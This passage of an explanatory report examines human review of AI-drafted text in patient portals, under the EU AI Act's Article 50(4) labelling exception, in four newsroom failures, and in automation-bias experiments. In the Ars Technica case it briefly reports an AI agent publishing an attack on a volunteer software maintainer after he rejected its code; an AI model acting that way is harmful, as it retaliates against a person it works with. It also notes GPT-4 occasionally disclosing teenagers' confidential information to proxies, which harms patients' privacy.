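Stanford excluded messages from drafting if they were not in English, had an attachment, or were sent by someone else on the patient's behalf. These exclusions accounted for 20% of the replies clinicians sent, and technical limits prevented drafts for another 5%. The exclusions partly reflect what the software could process, but excluding messages sent by proxies also has a safety benefit. Parents usually write about a sick child as proxies, so a message like the one about diabetic ketoacidosis in Biro's simulation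 would probably have received no draft.

Some evidence suggests that models can fail to recognize when a proxy is writing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a test in which GPT-4 answered portal messages from patients aged 12 to 17 and their proxies. GPT-4 correctly identified the proxy in 76% of the proxies' messages. It disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases, but even one disclosure to a teenager's parent can be serious.

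Patients' preferences for AI or human answers roughly follow the level of risk. TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* reports that, in a survey of 1,185 patients, 57.4% preferred a faster AI-generated answer to logistical questions, such as those about appointments or refills, but 63.1% would wait for a clinician to answer a medical question. For mental health support, 63.9% wanted to hear directly from a therapist. About half were comfortable with AI messages that a therapist had reviewed, and 44.3% with AI alone, so review made less difference than one might expect.

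The clinicians' workload suggests a similar division. Poursoltan and colleagues examined the changes physicians made to AI drafts. According to Cheng (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, corrections to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, but scheduling corrections took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A hospital could reasonably stop using AI to draft clinical interpretations, where a draft saves little time and an error does the most damage. For scheduling, it would do better to give the software accurate appointment information than to have doctors keep correcting the drafts.

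Another option is to approve wording in advance. *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system* describes a remote patient monitoring service that limits its messages to templates. Language models helped write the templates, and clinicians and telemedicine staff then reviewed and refined them. The templates cover missing measurements, appointments, and abnormal or critical readings. Fixed rules select the message, for instance when a patient's blood pressure or recent weight change passes a threshold.

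Reviewing templates lets clinicians give each one far more attention than they could give each of a thousand replies. But a mistake in a template reaches every patient who receives it, and if a threshold is badly chosen, a patient in danger could get a message meant for someone with a minor abnormality, or no message at all. Clinicians therefore need to check the rules for sending messages as carefully as the wording.

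The researchers who interviewed the 40 patients recommend that hospitals set rules for freely written drafts by clinical context and have the record system block any draft that a clinician has not reviewed. The system can confirm that a clinician opened the draft, scrolled to the end and clicked a button, but not that they compared the advice with the patient's symptoms, a step that most of Biro's physicians seem to have missed in the two emergencies.

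## News and public information: human review in place of an AI label

In California, a clinician's review of an AI-drafted message removes the duty to tell the patient that AI wrote it, and the European Union has a similar rule for news and other public information. Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, professional users of AI must disclose when they have used it to generate or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if the text has had "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A publisher with an approval gate can therefore leave the AI label off an article, which gives it a reason to set up a gate, or at least to claim that it has one.

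### Which texts need a label

The duty falls on the deployer, the person or organisation that chooses to use an AI system and decides how to use it. At a newspaper, this is normally the publishing company, not the individual journalist, even if the journalist is a freelancer under the company's control. Publishers outside the EU also have to comply if they foresee that people in the EU will read the text.

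The label must be clear to readers when they first see the text. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Publishers don't have to label text they generated before 2 August.

The exception for reviewed material covers only text. A deep fake, meaning an AI-generated image, recording or video that could pass as authentic, needs a label even if an editor has approved it. So a newspaper might have to label the picture above an article but not the article itself.

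Points 130 to 140 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets the rule on text. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

A text counts as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. Private correspondence, internal company documents and messages to a small closed group don't count. The text must also aim to inform, by conveying knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, justice, public health, the environment and consumer safety, along with any economic, scientific or cultural development that may be a relevant subject of public debate. The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

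| Needs a label unless a person has reviewed it | Outside the rule |
|---|---|
| An AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision | A chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see |
| AI-altered parts of a lifestyle article about diets and a disease | An AI-generated fantasy novel |
| AI-altered reports for investors on a listed company's website | Advertising or product descriptions with no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability |
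| A weather institute's AI-generated storm warning on social media | A consultant's AI-altered advice to a client |

The rule applies well beyond the press. A listed company that uses a language model to write its annual sustainability report can, like a newspaper, either label the text or have it properly reviewed. The rule's scope is least clear for culture and lifestyle. A review of a controversial film probably counts as a matter of public interest, but a list of beach novels might not, and the Commission accepts that what counts can change over time and with the context.

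### What counts as review

The law accepts either human review or editorial control. The European Commission defines human review as the deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body controls the text in practice and has the authority to approve, change or reject it based on its substance, including the accuracy of its facts and the reliability of its sources.

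Editorial authority alone is not enough, since an editor-in-chief could then claim control over a thousand articles a day that nobody had read. The guidelines rule out "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement", whether by a reviewer or an editorial body. Spelling or grammar checks, automated review and the mere existence of an editorial policy don't qualify either. National Law Review's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), which covers the draft guidelines of May 2026, therefore calls the exception narrow.

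This definition is stricter than California's, but it describes what reviewers must do without setting a standard for how well they do it. An editor who checks every figure in an article but misses an error has still carried out a review. One who checks only three of the ten figures has engaged with the substance, but the guidelines don't specify whether that is enough fact-checking.

A publisher can also lose the exception after a proper review. If someone uses AI to modify, supplement or reformulate a text after editorial sign-off, the result counts as AI-generated or manipulated, and any substantive AI intervention voids the exception. Sign-off covers only what the reviewer saw, as with certification in the British drug industry. A model that shortens an article after review can drop the word "alleged" without the reviewer seeing the change.

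In a newsroom, software may change an article after sign-off by writing headlines for search engines, producing a short version for the app or translating the article for another edition. Correcting a comma with AI presumably isn't a substantive change. A paraphrase meant to keep the meaning is harder to judge, because only someone who compares the two versions can tell whether it did. It is sensible to run such tools before sign-off or have a person review the new version. In the Commission's example of an AI translation that qualifies, a person has reviewed the translation.

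The exception also requires a person or organisation to hold editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for the publication and the review. The responsible party can be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. Readers must be able to find its identity and contact details easily, for example in a website's legal information. European media law already uses "editorial responsibility" to mean effective control over how a media outlet selects and organises what it publishes. The Commission wants the two meanings to stay consistent, but it also applies the AI Act's version to organisations outside the media.

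A company can hold this responsibility, so nobody has to name the person who reviewed a particular article. FINRA's rule for brokers is stricter on this point.

### One council report, two outcomes

Suppose a regional newspaper feeds the minutes of a town council meeting to a language model, which writes a report that the council will cut its bus subsidy by €1.2 million. The reporter who covers the council compares the draft with the minutes, finds that the cut is €120,000 and corrects the figure. She also calls a councillor to check a quotation. The editor reads the revised draft, asks for a sentence on which routes are affected and approves the report. The publishing company accepts legal responsibility, and its contact details are on the website. The newspaper can publish this report without an AI label.

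Now suppose the newspaper is short of staff. A second AI system checks the draft and reports no problems, and an editor corrects two typing errors and clicks "approve". The company's editorial policy and legal responsibility are the same, but this report needs a label because software did the substantive review and the editor checked only the language. The Commission gives a nearly identical arrangement as an example of insufficient review.

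If the second system caught the wrong figure, the two published reports could be identical. A reader couldn't tell which one needed a label, and neither could an authority unless it found out what had happened in the newsroom.

The website's software may later use a model to cut the first report to 50 words for the app. If the short version describes the council as "ending" the subsidy, the newspaper needs to review or label that version, but the full report keeps its exemption.

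### What publishers have to document

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how organisations can show that they comply. Independent experts drew it up, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The law firm Morais Leitão notes that the Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July, and that the AI Board, on which the member states sit, did so the next day. Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

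The duty to prove review shrank with each version. In the first draft, released in December, the European Commission (2025) required publishers relying on the exception to keep "minimal documentation", including the date of approval and a reference to the final approved version, such as a file name or web address. The second draft, released in March, kept the phrase but dropped both items (European Commission, 2026). The final text asks for a policy and states that organisations don't have to document the review of individual texts (European Commission, 2026).

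| Proof of review | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility | Required | Required | Required, except from qualifying media |
| Overview of the measures and staff for review | Required | Required | Required, except from qualifying media |
| Date of review and approval | Required | Not required | Not required |
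| Reference to the approved version | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Special route for media | None | May rely on existing processes to show compliance | May rely on the exception by applying existing procedures and standards |

Media service providers can use the special route if they already follow editorial standards and come under media regulation or self-regulation. Other signatories must have a policy, proportionate to their size, on human review or editorial control before publication. They may also record details such as the nature of the review or how they used AI.

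In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected that the first draft's requirements would formalise editorial work in an unacceptable way. They mainly argued that making newsrooms keep records to qualify for a journalistic exemption would give the authorities indirect oversight of editorial decisions. The unions thought this hard to reconcile with the constitutional protection of the press in Sweden and Norway, and warned that it would undermine the exemptions for journalism in data protection law. They added that editorial control already rests on law and press ethics, so the risk of harm is lower at outlets that have it than elsewhere. They wanted the Code to presume that media with legal responsibility for their content also exercise editorial control.

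The final text gives them most of this. Media can use their existing procedures, no one has to log individual approvals, and the Code is not to affect editorial independence or the protection of sources. But it does not create a presumption, because an outlet has to apply its procedures to the AI-generated text, not just have them. A newspaper that published AI articles without reading them would still have to label them.

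The unions raise a serious point about oversight. An official checking whether an article qualified would have to ask who approved it and when, and might ask most often about articles the government disliked. But the two dropped items were probably a small burden, since publishing software commonly stores the date and version of each change.

An authority with a reference to the approved version could compare it with the published one and see whether anything had changed after sign-off. The rule against later AI changes is very hard to enforce without that reference. However, a date and a file name would not have shown that the reviewer checked any facts.

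The concession to organisations outside the press is harder to defend. Press freedom is a good reason not to inspect a newspaper's approvals, but it doesn't justify letting an energy company keep no record of who checked its AI-written sustainability report. The Code could have exempted the media and kept the record of the date and version for everyone else.

Most signatories so far are in that second group. As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 219 signatories to the section on labelling, including Lufthansa, Iberdrola and Bulgari. The news publishers on the list are mainly Lithuanian, such as Delfi, 15min and Lrytas, or Greek, such as Alter Ego Media. Other newsrooms may see little to gain from signing, because the guidelines already let media rely on their existing processes. *Label Me This* (2026), an article by the American law firm Jones Walker, points out that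 organisations that don't sign should expect to compare their own measures with the Code and may receive more requests for information.

### The incentive to review, and the incentive to say so

A publisher with an AI-written article on a matter of public interest can review it properly, label it, or glance at it and claim the exception for human review. Suppose a proper review costs €10 in staff time, a label costs €4 in lost readers and advertising, and a glance costs €0.50. An honest publisher would choose the label because it is cheaper than the review, but would choose the review if the label cost €15. The exception therefore encourages proper review only when a label would cost more than the review.

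Cheating becomes more attractive when a label costs the publisher more. If the label costs €4, the cheapest honest option is to use it, and a glance saves €3.50 by comparison. If the label costs €15, the cheapest honest option is the €10 review, and a glance saves €9.50. Suppose a publisher caught after 10,000 such articles would be fined €350,000, or €35 an article. To deter cheating, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 10% in the first case and about 27% in the second.

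Some evidence suggests that AI labels put the publishers who use them at a disadvantage. Jones Walker mentions industry research in which disclosing the use of AI reportedly made people much less likely to click on advertisements, though news readers may react differently. The firm also describes an "implied truth effect", found in research on misinformation warnings, in which labelling some content makes unlabelled content more credible. If AI labels work the same way, a publisher that falsely claims to have reviewed its text avoids the label's stigma and also gains credibility because honest competitors label theirs.

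The chance of getting caught is probably low. The AI Act also requires the makers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, by 2 December 2026 for systems that were already on the market. These marks can help an authority find unlabelled AI-generated articles, although heavy editing may weaken a mark in text. A mark shows where the text came from but not whether anyone checked it. An authority could ask for the publisher's review policy, but a policy does not count as evidence of review under the guidelines.

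Errors in the article are weak evidence too. An invented quotation suggests that nobody checked the facts, but the publisher can reply that a reviewer checked them and missed the error. Biro's experiment with doctors makes that reply believable.

Established newspapers weigh the choice differently, because a libel case or a public retraction can harm them more than any label. They already employ editors, and the exception mostly spares them from labelling articles they would have checked anyway. The exception does least for readers of little-known sites that publish large volumes of cheaply produced text. Search Engine Journal's *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions* tells online publishers that the exceptions may let some of them "off the hook", and such sites are likely to see the rule that way.

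A more basic objection is that review and labelling serve different purposes. According to the Code, the label is meant to inform people of a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Review is meant to make the text trustworthy, but it doesn't tell readers about that origin, so it doesn't help someone who wants to avoid AI-written news altogether.

The argument for replacing AI labels with human review is that most readers care more about whether a story is true and who will correct it than about whether AI helped produce it. Newsrooms also use AI in so many small ways that readers would soon stop noticing labels on all of that work. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on people actually reviewing the stories.

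### Four newsroom failures

The following cases show different ways that human review before publication can fail. None of them tested Article 50(4), because they all happened before it applied and at publishers outside the EU.

In November 2022, the American technology site CNET began publishing AI-drafted articles explaining personal finance. Editors outlined the stories, then expanded and edited the drafts before publication. In a note that readers could open from the byline, CNET told them that an editor had checked the facts. Yet one article said that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year. It would earn $300, bringing the balance to $10,300.

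After outsiders pointed out errors in January 2023, CNET audited all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them, or 53%. Connie Guglielmo, then its editor-in-chief, said only a small number of the corrections were substantial. Others fixed transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague language, and some articles had phrases too close to other people's work. The audit doesn't show what share of errors the editors caught, because nobody counted the ones they removed before publication. But an editor who checked the interest calculation would have found the mistake in seconds, so the promised fact-check was either very light or absent.

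In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books. Ten of them did not exist, although the list credited them to real authors such as Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. A freelancer had used AI to compile the list and admitted that he hadn't checked it. He was working for King Features, a Hearst-owned syndicate that supplied the supplement to the Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer.

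No one in the Sun-Times newsroom approved the text. The newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said it did not normally review such supplements because it had assumed the supplier would. The newspaper had editors and a review process for its own journalism, but the supplement bypassed both. The text was misrouted because its review tier was based on its source rather than its content.

Article 50(4) might not have helped, even in Europe. The European Commission does not treat an organisation as a deployer if it only passes on AI-generated content from others and has no authority over how they used AI. A newspaper that bought a finished supplement could therefore argue that the syndicate was responsible for the label, and a list of holiday reading may not be a matter of public interest.

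In November 2025 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn printed a business report on car sales that ended with a chatbot's offer to write a snappier version for the front page. In an editor's note, the paper admitted that someone had used AI to edit the report, in violation of its policy. It did not publicly name whoever approved the page.

Anyone who read the last paragraph before printing would have noticed the problem, so no one read the finished text to the end. The case resembles the one the Commission had in mind when it wrote the rule on changes after sign-off. If AI is used in the last round of editing, earlier checks on the reporter's copy don't cover the text the paper prints.

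In February 2026 the American technology site Ars Technica retracted an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used software library. An AI agent had published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The article quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said, and he pointed out the error. One of its two writers said he had been ill, had used AI tools to help extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog, and had not checked them against the original. He added that his co-author had no part in the mistake.

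Ars Technica banned AI-generated material unless it was labeled and served as a demonstration. The public explanations did not identify an editor who had checked the quotations. An editor could easily have done so, because the blog post was public and searching for each quotation would have exposed the invented ones. But editors have little reason to suspect that software supplied the quotations in an experienced reporter's article, and they can't apply a rule about AI text if they don't know the article contains any.

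| Case | Was there a gate? | Who approved the text | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET, 2022–23 | Yes, for every AI draft | CNET's editors | Wrong financial figures and borrowed phrases, with corrections to 41 of 77 articles |
| Chicago Sun-Times, 2025 | Not for bought-in supplements | No one in its newsroom | Ten invented books in a list of 15 |
| Dawn, 2025 | A policy against the use, which someone ignored | Not publicly named | A chatbot's closing offer, in print |
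| Ars Technica, 2026 | A policy against unlabelled AI text, which a reporter broke | Not publicly named | Invented quotations from a real person |

Of the four, only CNET had a review step designed for AI drafts, and its editors knew the drafts were AI-generated. A stricter definition of review might have helped there, since CNET's byline note had already promised fact-checking, which is the Commission's minimum. At the other three, the people who could have stopped publication either never saw the text or may not have known that AI had contributed to it.

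A newsroom can reduce that second risk by having reporters tell their editors about any AI use in a story, including for research and quotations, whether or not readers will see a label. In 2023, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material, so a reporter must check a quotation from a chatbot as they would one from an anonymous caller, before an editor sees the story.

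## Why attentive reviewers miss errors in AI drafts

In most of the newsroom failures, nobody seems to have checked the faulty passage before publication. But errors also get past people who read the whole draft and mean to check it, as most of the physicians in Biro's experiment did. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The term describes the outcome more than its causes, several of which can affect a rested, conscientious reader within a single review.

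### What happens during a single review

Suppose a council asks a language model to turn 40 pages of rules into a web page about a heating grant. According to the draft, households with an income below £31,000 can claim £500 until 31 March. The real limit is £21,000, and the draft omits the rule that tenants need their landlord's consent. An officer who knows the scheme fairly well reads the page before release.

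If a colleague had asked her for the income limit, she might have said "twenty-something thousand" and then looked it up. Because the draft already gives £31,000, she considers only whether that figure is plausible, and it is. This is anchoring, in which people start from the first value they see and adjust too little. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments on how people use AI advice. In one, by Agudo and colleagues, people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were significantly more likely to accept it when it was wrong.

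The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports a similar effect in a hiring experiment. Participants' choices showed little bias without AI suggestions, but they followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. Both experiments concerned judgements and selections, not text. The closest evidence from text is Chen and colleagues' study of oncologists, whose edited replies resembled GPT-4's drafts more than the replies they wrote unaided.

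The style of an AI draft also doesn't help the officer find errors. When a person writes a draft, a vague or clumsy sentence often marks the point where the writer was unsure, and an experienced editor looks there first. A language model can write the wrong limit as smoothly as the right deadline. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) proposes that people may skip effortful reasoning when an AI's answer is fast, fluent and seemingly authoritative, and that awkward wording can make them think harder. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments varied the AI's accuracy, not its fluency. Fluency has the weakest experimental support of the mechanisms described here.

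The missing sentence about landlords is a different problem because, as with a warning left out of a drug company's email, there are no words on the page for the officer to doubt. Romeo and Conti cite a 2024 study by Matzen and colleagues in which users found it harder to detect targets that an AI had missed than to detect its false alarms. In another study, radiologists who used heatmaps showing where an AI had found something apparently neglected the unmarked areas.

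It isn't clear how far this applies to writing. The physicians in Biro's study missed the errors in the two drafts that overlooked an emergency about as often as those in the two drafts with a visible mistake, though a sample of 20 could easily be too small to show a difference.

Finally, checking takes time. If the page contains 40 factual claims and each takes three minutes to find in the rules, a full check takes two hours. If one claim in 50 is wrong, the officer will find an error every two and a half hours on average. Almost every check will seem unnecessary, and if she skips one that would have caught an error, the harm falls on a household that applies for a grant it can't have.

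If the officer has half an hour, she can check ten of the 40 claims. Ten may be enough if her doubts tend to fall on the claims that are wrong. But if every claim is worded with equal confidence, her choice may be little better than random, in which case she will find about a quarter of the errors. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which Romeo and Conti discuss, found that people are more likely to trust automation too much when its output is harder to verify.

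### Checking an AI's figures against a table

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026) tested how effort, money and attitudes affect how people check AI output. The researchers gave 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's emissions of one type in 2020, and participants had to accept it or flag it as wrong. The researchers had prepared the values themselves and modelled the errors on those that language models make in this task.

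The researchers varied three things at random. Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they flagged an error, while the others only had to flag it. For each participant, the first three values were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants also learned that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75. The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation.

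| What differed | Wrong values accepted | Right values flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants had to type the correct value | More | Fewer | 68%, against 66% without the requirement |
| The first three values were all wrong | No meaningful change | Slightly more, possibly by chance | No meaningful change |
| Participants could earn a bonus | No meaningful change | Slightly more | No meaningful change |
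| Participants had a more favourable view of AI | More | Fewer | Lower |

The typing requirement made people flag less overall, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

Accuracy weights missed errors and false alarms equally, but at an approval gate a missed error usually does far more harm. By that standard, the typing requirement probably made the review worse. Much approval software has the same flaw, since approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag suspect values and another correct them, so that nobody can save work by accepting an error.

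The bonus may have failed because it was small and few people could win it. Another possibility is that participants were already trying hard and missed errors they didn't know how to recognise. The results for different types of error support this explanation:

| Error in the suggested value | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| A misspelt value, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions | about 77% |
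| A value that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules, shown at the bottom of every screen, required, for instance, that a value cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage. More than two-thirds of participants still accepted the value that broke the rules. Participants spent about as long on wrong values (54 seconds on average) as on right ones (55 seconds), so the errors don't seem to have made them hesitate.

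A proofreader can spot "£5000,00", and anyone who opens the source can see that a figure is from last year. It is harder to notice that a sales total covers only one division, or that a drug trial excluded the patients the article is about, because the numbers match the source and only their interpretation is wrong.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did, and people with more favourable views let more errors through. The study measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, so another trait that sceptics share could explain the result. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI, which suggests that an ordinary group of reviewers won't contain many sceptics.

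The first impression made no difference, perhaps because three tables were too few to form a lasting one. Nourani and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti review, found, however, that people relied on a system more and made more errors if they saw its strengths first.

The experiment's main limit is that nobody worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many participants would have misread the tables anyway. The participants were also paid online workers, not specialists, and they checked single numbers after being asked directly whether each one was correct. A reviewer of a draft first has to pick out the claims that need checking, and can miss errors at that step too.

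### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Every suggestion in Beck's experiment supposedly came from an AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have treated a colleague's suggestions differently. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, varied only the stated source of the suggestion. They showed each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an algorithmic grading system had. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

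The suggested grade of 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved a 2. The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points in either version.

| Version | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference, with 95% confidence interval |
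|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

The gap was 22% larger when a harsh grade came from an AI than when it came from a colleague, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. This is the adjusted difference of 0.300 divided by the colleague gap of 1.384. Without the adjustment, the difference is 0.200, or 14%. In both cases, the label moved the average grade by less than a third of a point on a ten-point scale.

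A much larger gap remained under both labels. Even when the harsh grade came from a colleague, the average teacher ended up 1.4 points from a fair grade that they could work out by counting the correct answers. As Silicon Canals points out in an article on the study, this failure is not specific to AI. People anchor on a suggested answer whoever supplied it, and the AI label added a little to that effect. It is uncertain how much of the gap was due to anchoring, because every teacher saw a suggested grade. Some may have marked by their own standards, for example by giving a weak student credit for effort.

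For lenient grades, the researchers found no significant difference between the labels. But the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, so this result alone doesn't show that teachers treated the two sources alike. A model that combined both versions provides better evidence for the asymmetry, because the effect of the AI label differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

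Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. After grading, the teachers rated the colleague or the AI on qualities such as ability and responsibility. In the harsh version, perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The two overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the asymmetry itself. Teachers gave their ratings after deciding on the grade, so those who had just let a harsh grade stand had a reason to rate its source highly. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, although the gap was smaller in the harsh one.

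No one appears to have tested whether the same asymmetry occurs in text. If it does, reviewers would be slower to question a draft that wrongly refuses a customer a refund than one that wrongly grants it, because the refusal sounds like it was written by someone who knows the policy. An organisation might then catch more of the errors that cost it money than of those that cost its customers money.

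The experiment was deliberately easy, with one exercise, no time pressure and the answer key on the screen. It measured how willing teachers were to overrule a visibly wrong grade, not how well they could find a hidden error.

### The Wharton study behind the headlines

*Wharton Study Finds 'AI Writes, Humans Review' Model Failing* (gentic.news, March 2026) reported research from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School on businesses where AI drafts content and employees review it. According to the article, which is labelled AI-generated, reviewers often missed errors because of overload, lack of expertise and too much trust in the software. The article doesn't name a paper, and no published Wharton study of business workflows appears to match its description.

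The source is probably Shaw and Nave's Wharton preprint from January 2026. A second article, gentic.news' *Wharton Study*, uses the same phrase about AI writing and humans reviewing, and attributes the finding to work on "cognitive surrender", the term Shaw and Nave coined for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education's summary (2026) describes three experiments and presents the findings as important for managers, but the experiments did not take place in businesses.

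The researchers tested reasoning by giving 1,372 participants questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have an obvious but wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Those participants consulted it on more than half of the questions.

In the first experiment, people with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Some of this 40-point swing is to be expected from anyone who takes advice. The 15-point drop is more troubling, because it means the chatbot led people into mistakes they would have avoided alone. The experiment's main strength is its comparison with unaided people, which Beck's and Biro's studies both lack.

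Using the chatbot also made participants more confident, even when it had misled them. In a later experiment, the researchers paid for each correct answer and told participants whether they were right. These changes improved performance but didn't eliminate the effect of wrong advice. This result and Beck's suggest that paying reviewers for accuracy is at best a partial remedy.

The study is therefore good evidence that a confident wrong answer can displace a person's own reasoning. But it doesn't support the headline that human review of AI writing is failing in business, because the participants had asked for and received help with a puzzle and weren't reviewing a draft. The second gentic.news article reports that participants followed wrong suggestions 79.8% of the time. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't measure the share of errors an editor would miss.

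### Do reviewers simply trust AI too much?

The simplest explanation of automation bias is that people overestimate the machine. Beck's results on attitudes fit this explanation, as does Shaw and Nave's finding that people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its answers. If this were the full explanation, sceptical reviewers would avoid the bias, and organisations could solve the problem by warning everyone else.

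People can have a low opinion of an AI tool in general and still start from the answer it gives them. Several studies in Romeo and Conti's review do not fit the explanation that people rely on AI because they think highly of it. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when it supposedly came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. The Greek teachers were also unenthusiastic, and their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5.

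In a dermatology study, Küper and colleagues found that trust explained at most 24.1% of the variation in how much people relied on AI, including cases where relying on it was right. Klingbeil and colleagues found that people with a stronger general tendency to trust relied on advice less, while trust in the particular situation increased reliance.

People's existing beliefs can influence their decisions more than the source of the advice they receive. In a study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts with the help of an algorithm's scores. When teachers had similarly low scores, participants were more inclined to act on the score of a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than one with a Dutch name. Participants showed no general deference to the algorithm, and two other studies in the review also found no automation bias. Likewise, an editor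 who already thinks a politician is dishonest may be slow to question a draft that accuses him of lying, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Romeo and Conti conclude that trust is central to automation bias but can't explain it alone, and that trust interacts with expertise, knowledge of AI and the difficulty of checking. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most, apparently because they overestimated how well they understood it. People with extensive knowledge came closest to relying on it the right amount.

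In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling participants that the AI could make errors led them to check more, but emphasising their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. This suggests that requiring reviewers to sign off, which is meant to make them careful by making them responsible, won't change how they read unless they also have a specific reason to expect mistakes. The stakes were hypothetical, though, and a doctor who could lose a licence may respond differently.

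The review has limits. Most of its 35 studies, which had 19,774 participants in total, asked people to judge recommendations such as a diagnosis or a risk score, and healthcare was the most common field. The studies usually measured automation bias as agreement with wrong advice. This can overstate the AI's effect because it also counts people who would have made the same mistake without any advice.

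### Over-correction and the value of expertise

Reviewers can also reject good work. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that on average the predictions did not improve their performance. In Beck's experiment, one correct value came from a table that required knowledge of two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted the value, and the rest flagged it as wrong.

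Beck's results give only limited support to the advice to choose sceptical reviewers. The sceptics flagged more wrong values and more right ones, and were more accurate overall. But four of the seven values were wrong, which raises the accuracy of anyone inclined to say "wrong". At most approval gates, far fewer drafts contain errors, so the same inclination would produce more false alarms for each error caught.

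In an invented example, 5 of 100 drafts contain an error. A trusting reviewer catches 60% of the faulty drafts and needlessly holds 5% of the sound ones. A sceptical reviewer catches 80% and needlessly holds 15%.

| Invented figures, per 100 drafts | Trusting reviewer | Sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts released | 2 | 1 |
| Sound drafts held | 4.75 | 14.25 |
| Correct decisions | 93% | 85% |
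| Precision | 39% | 22% |

The sceptic makes more than twice as many mistakes but releases half as many faulty drafts. For each extra faulty draft caught, the sceptic holds 9.5 more sound ones, and so is the better choice only if releasing a faulty draft does more than 9.5 times as much harm as holding a sound one. That is very likely for a drug dose and unlikely for an office newsletter.

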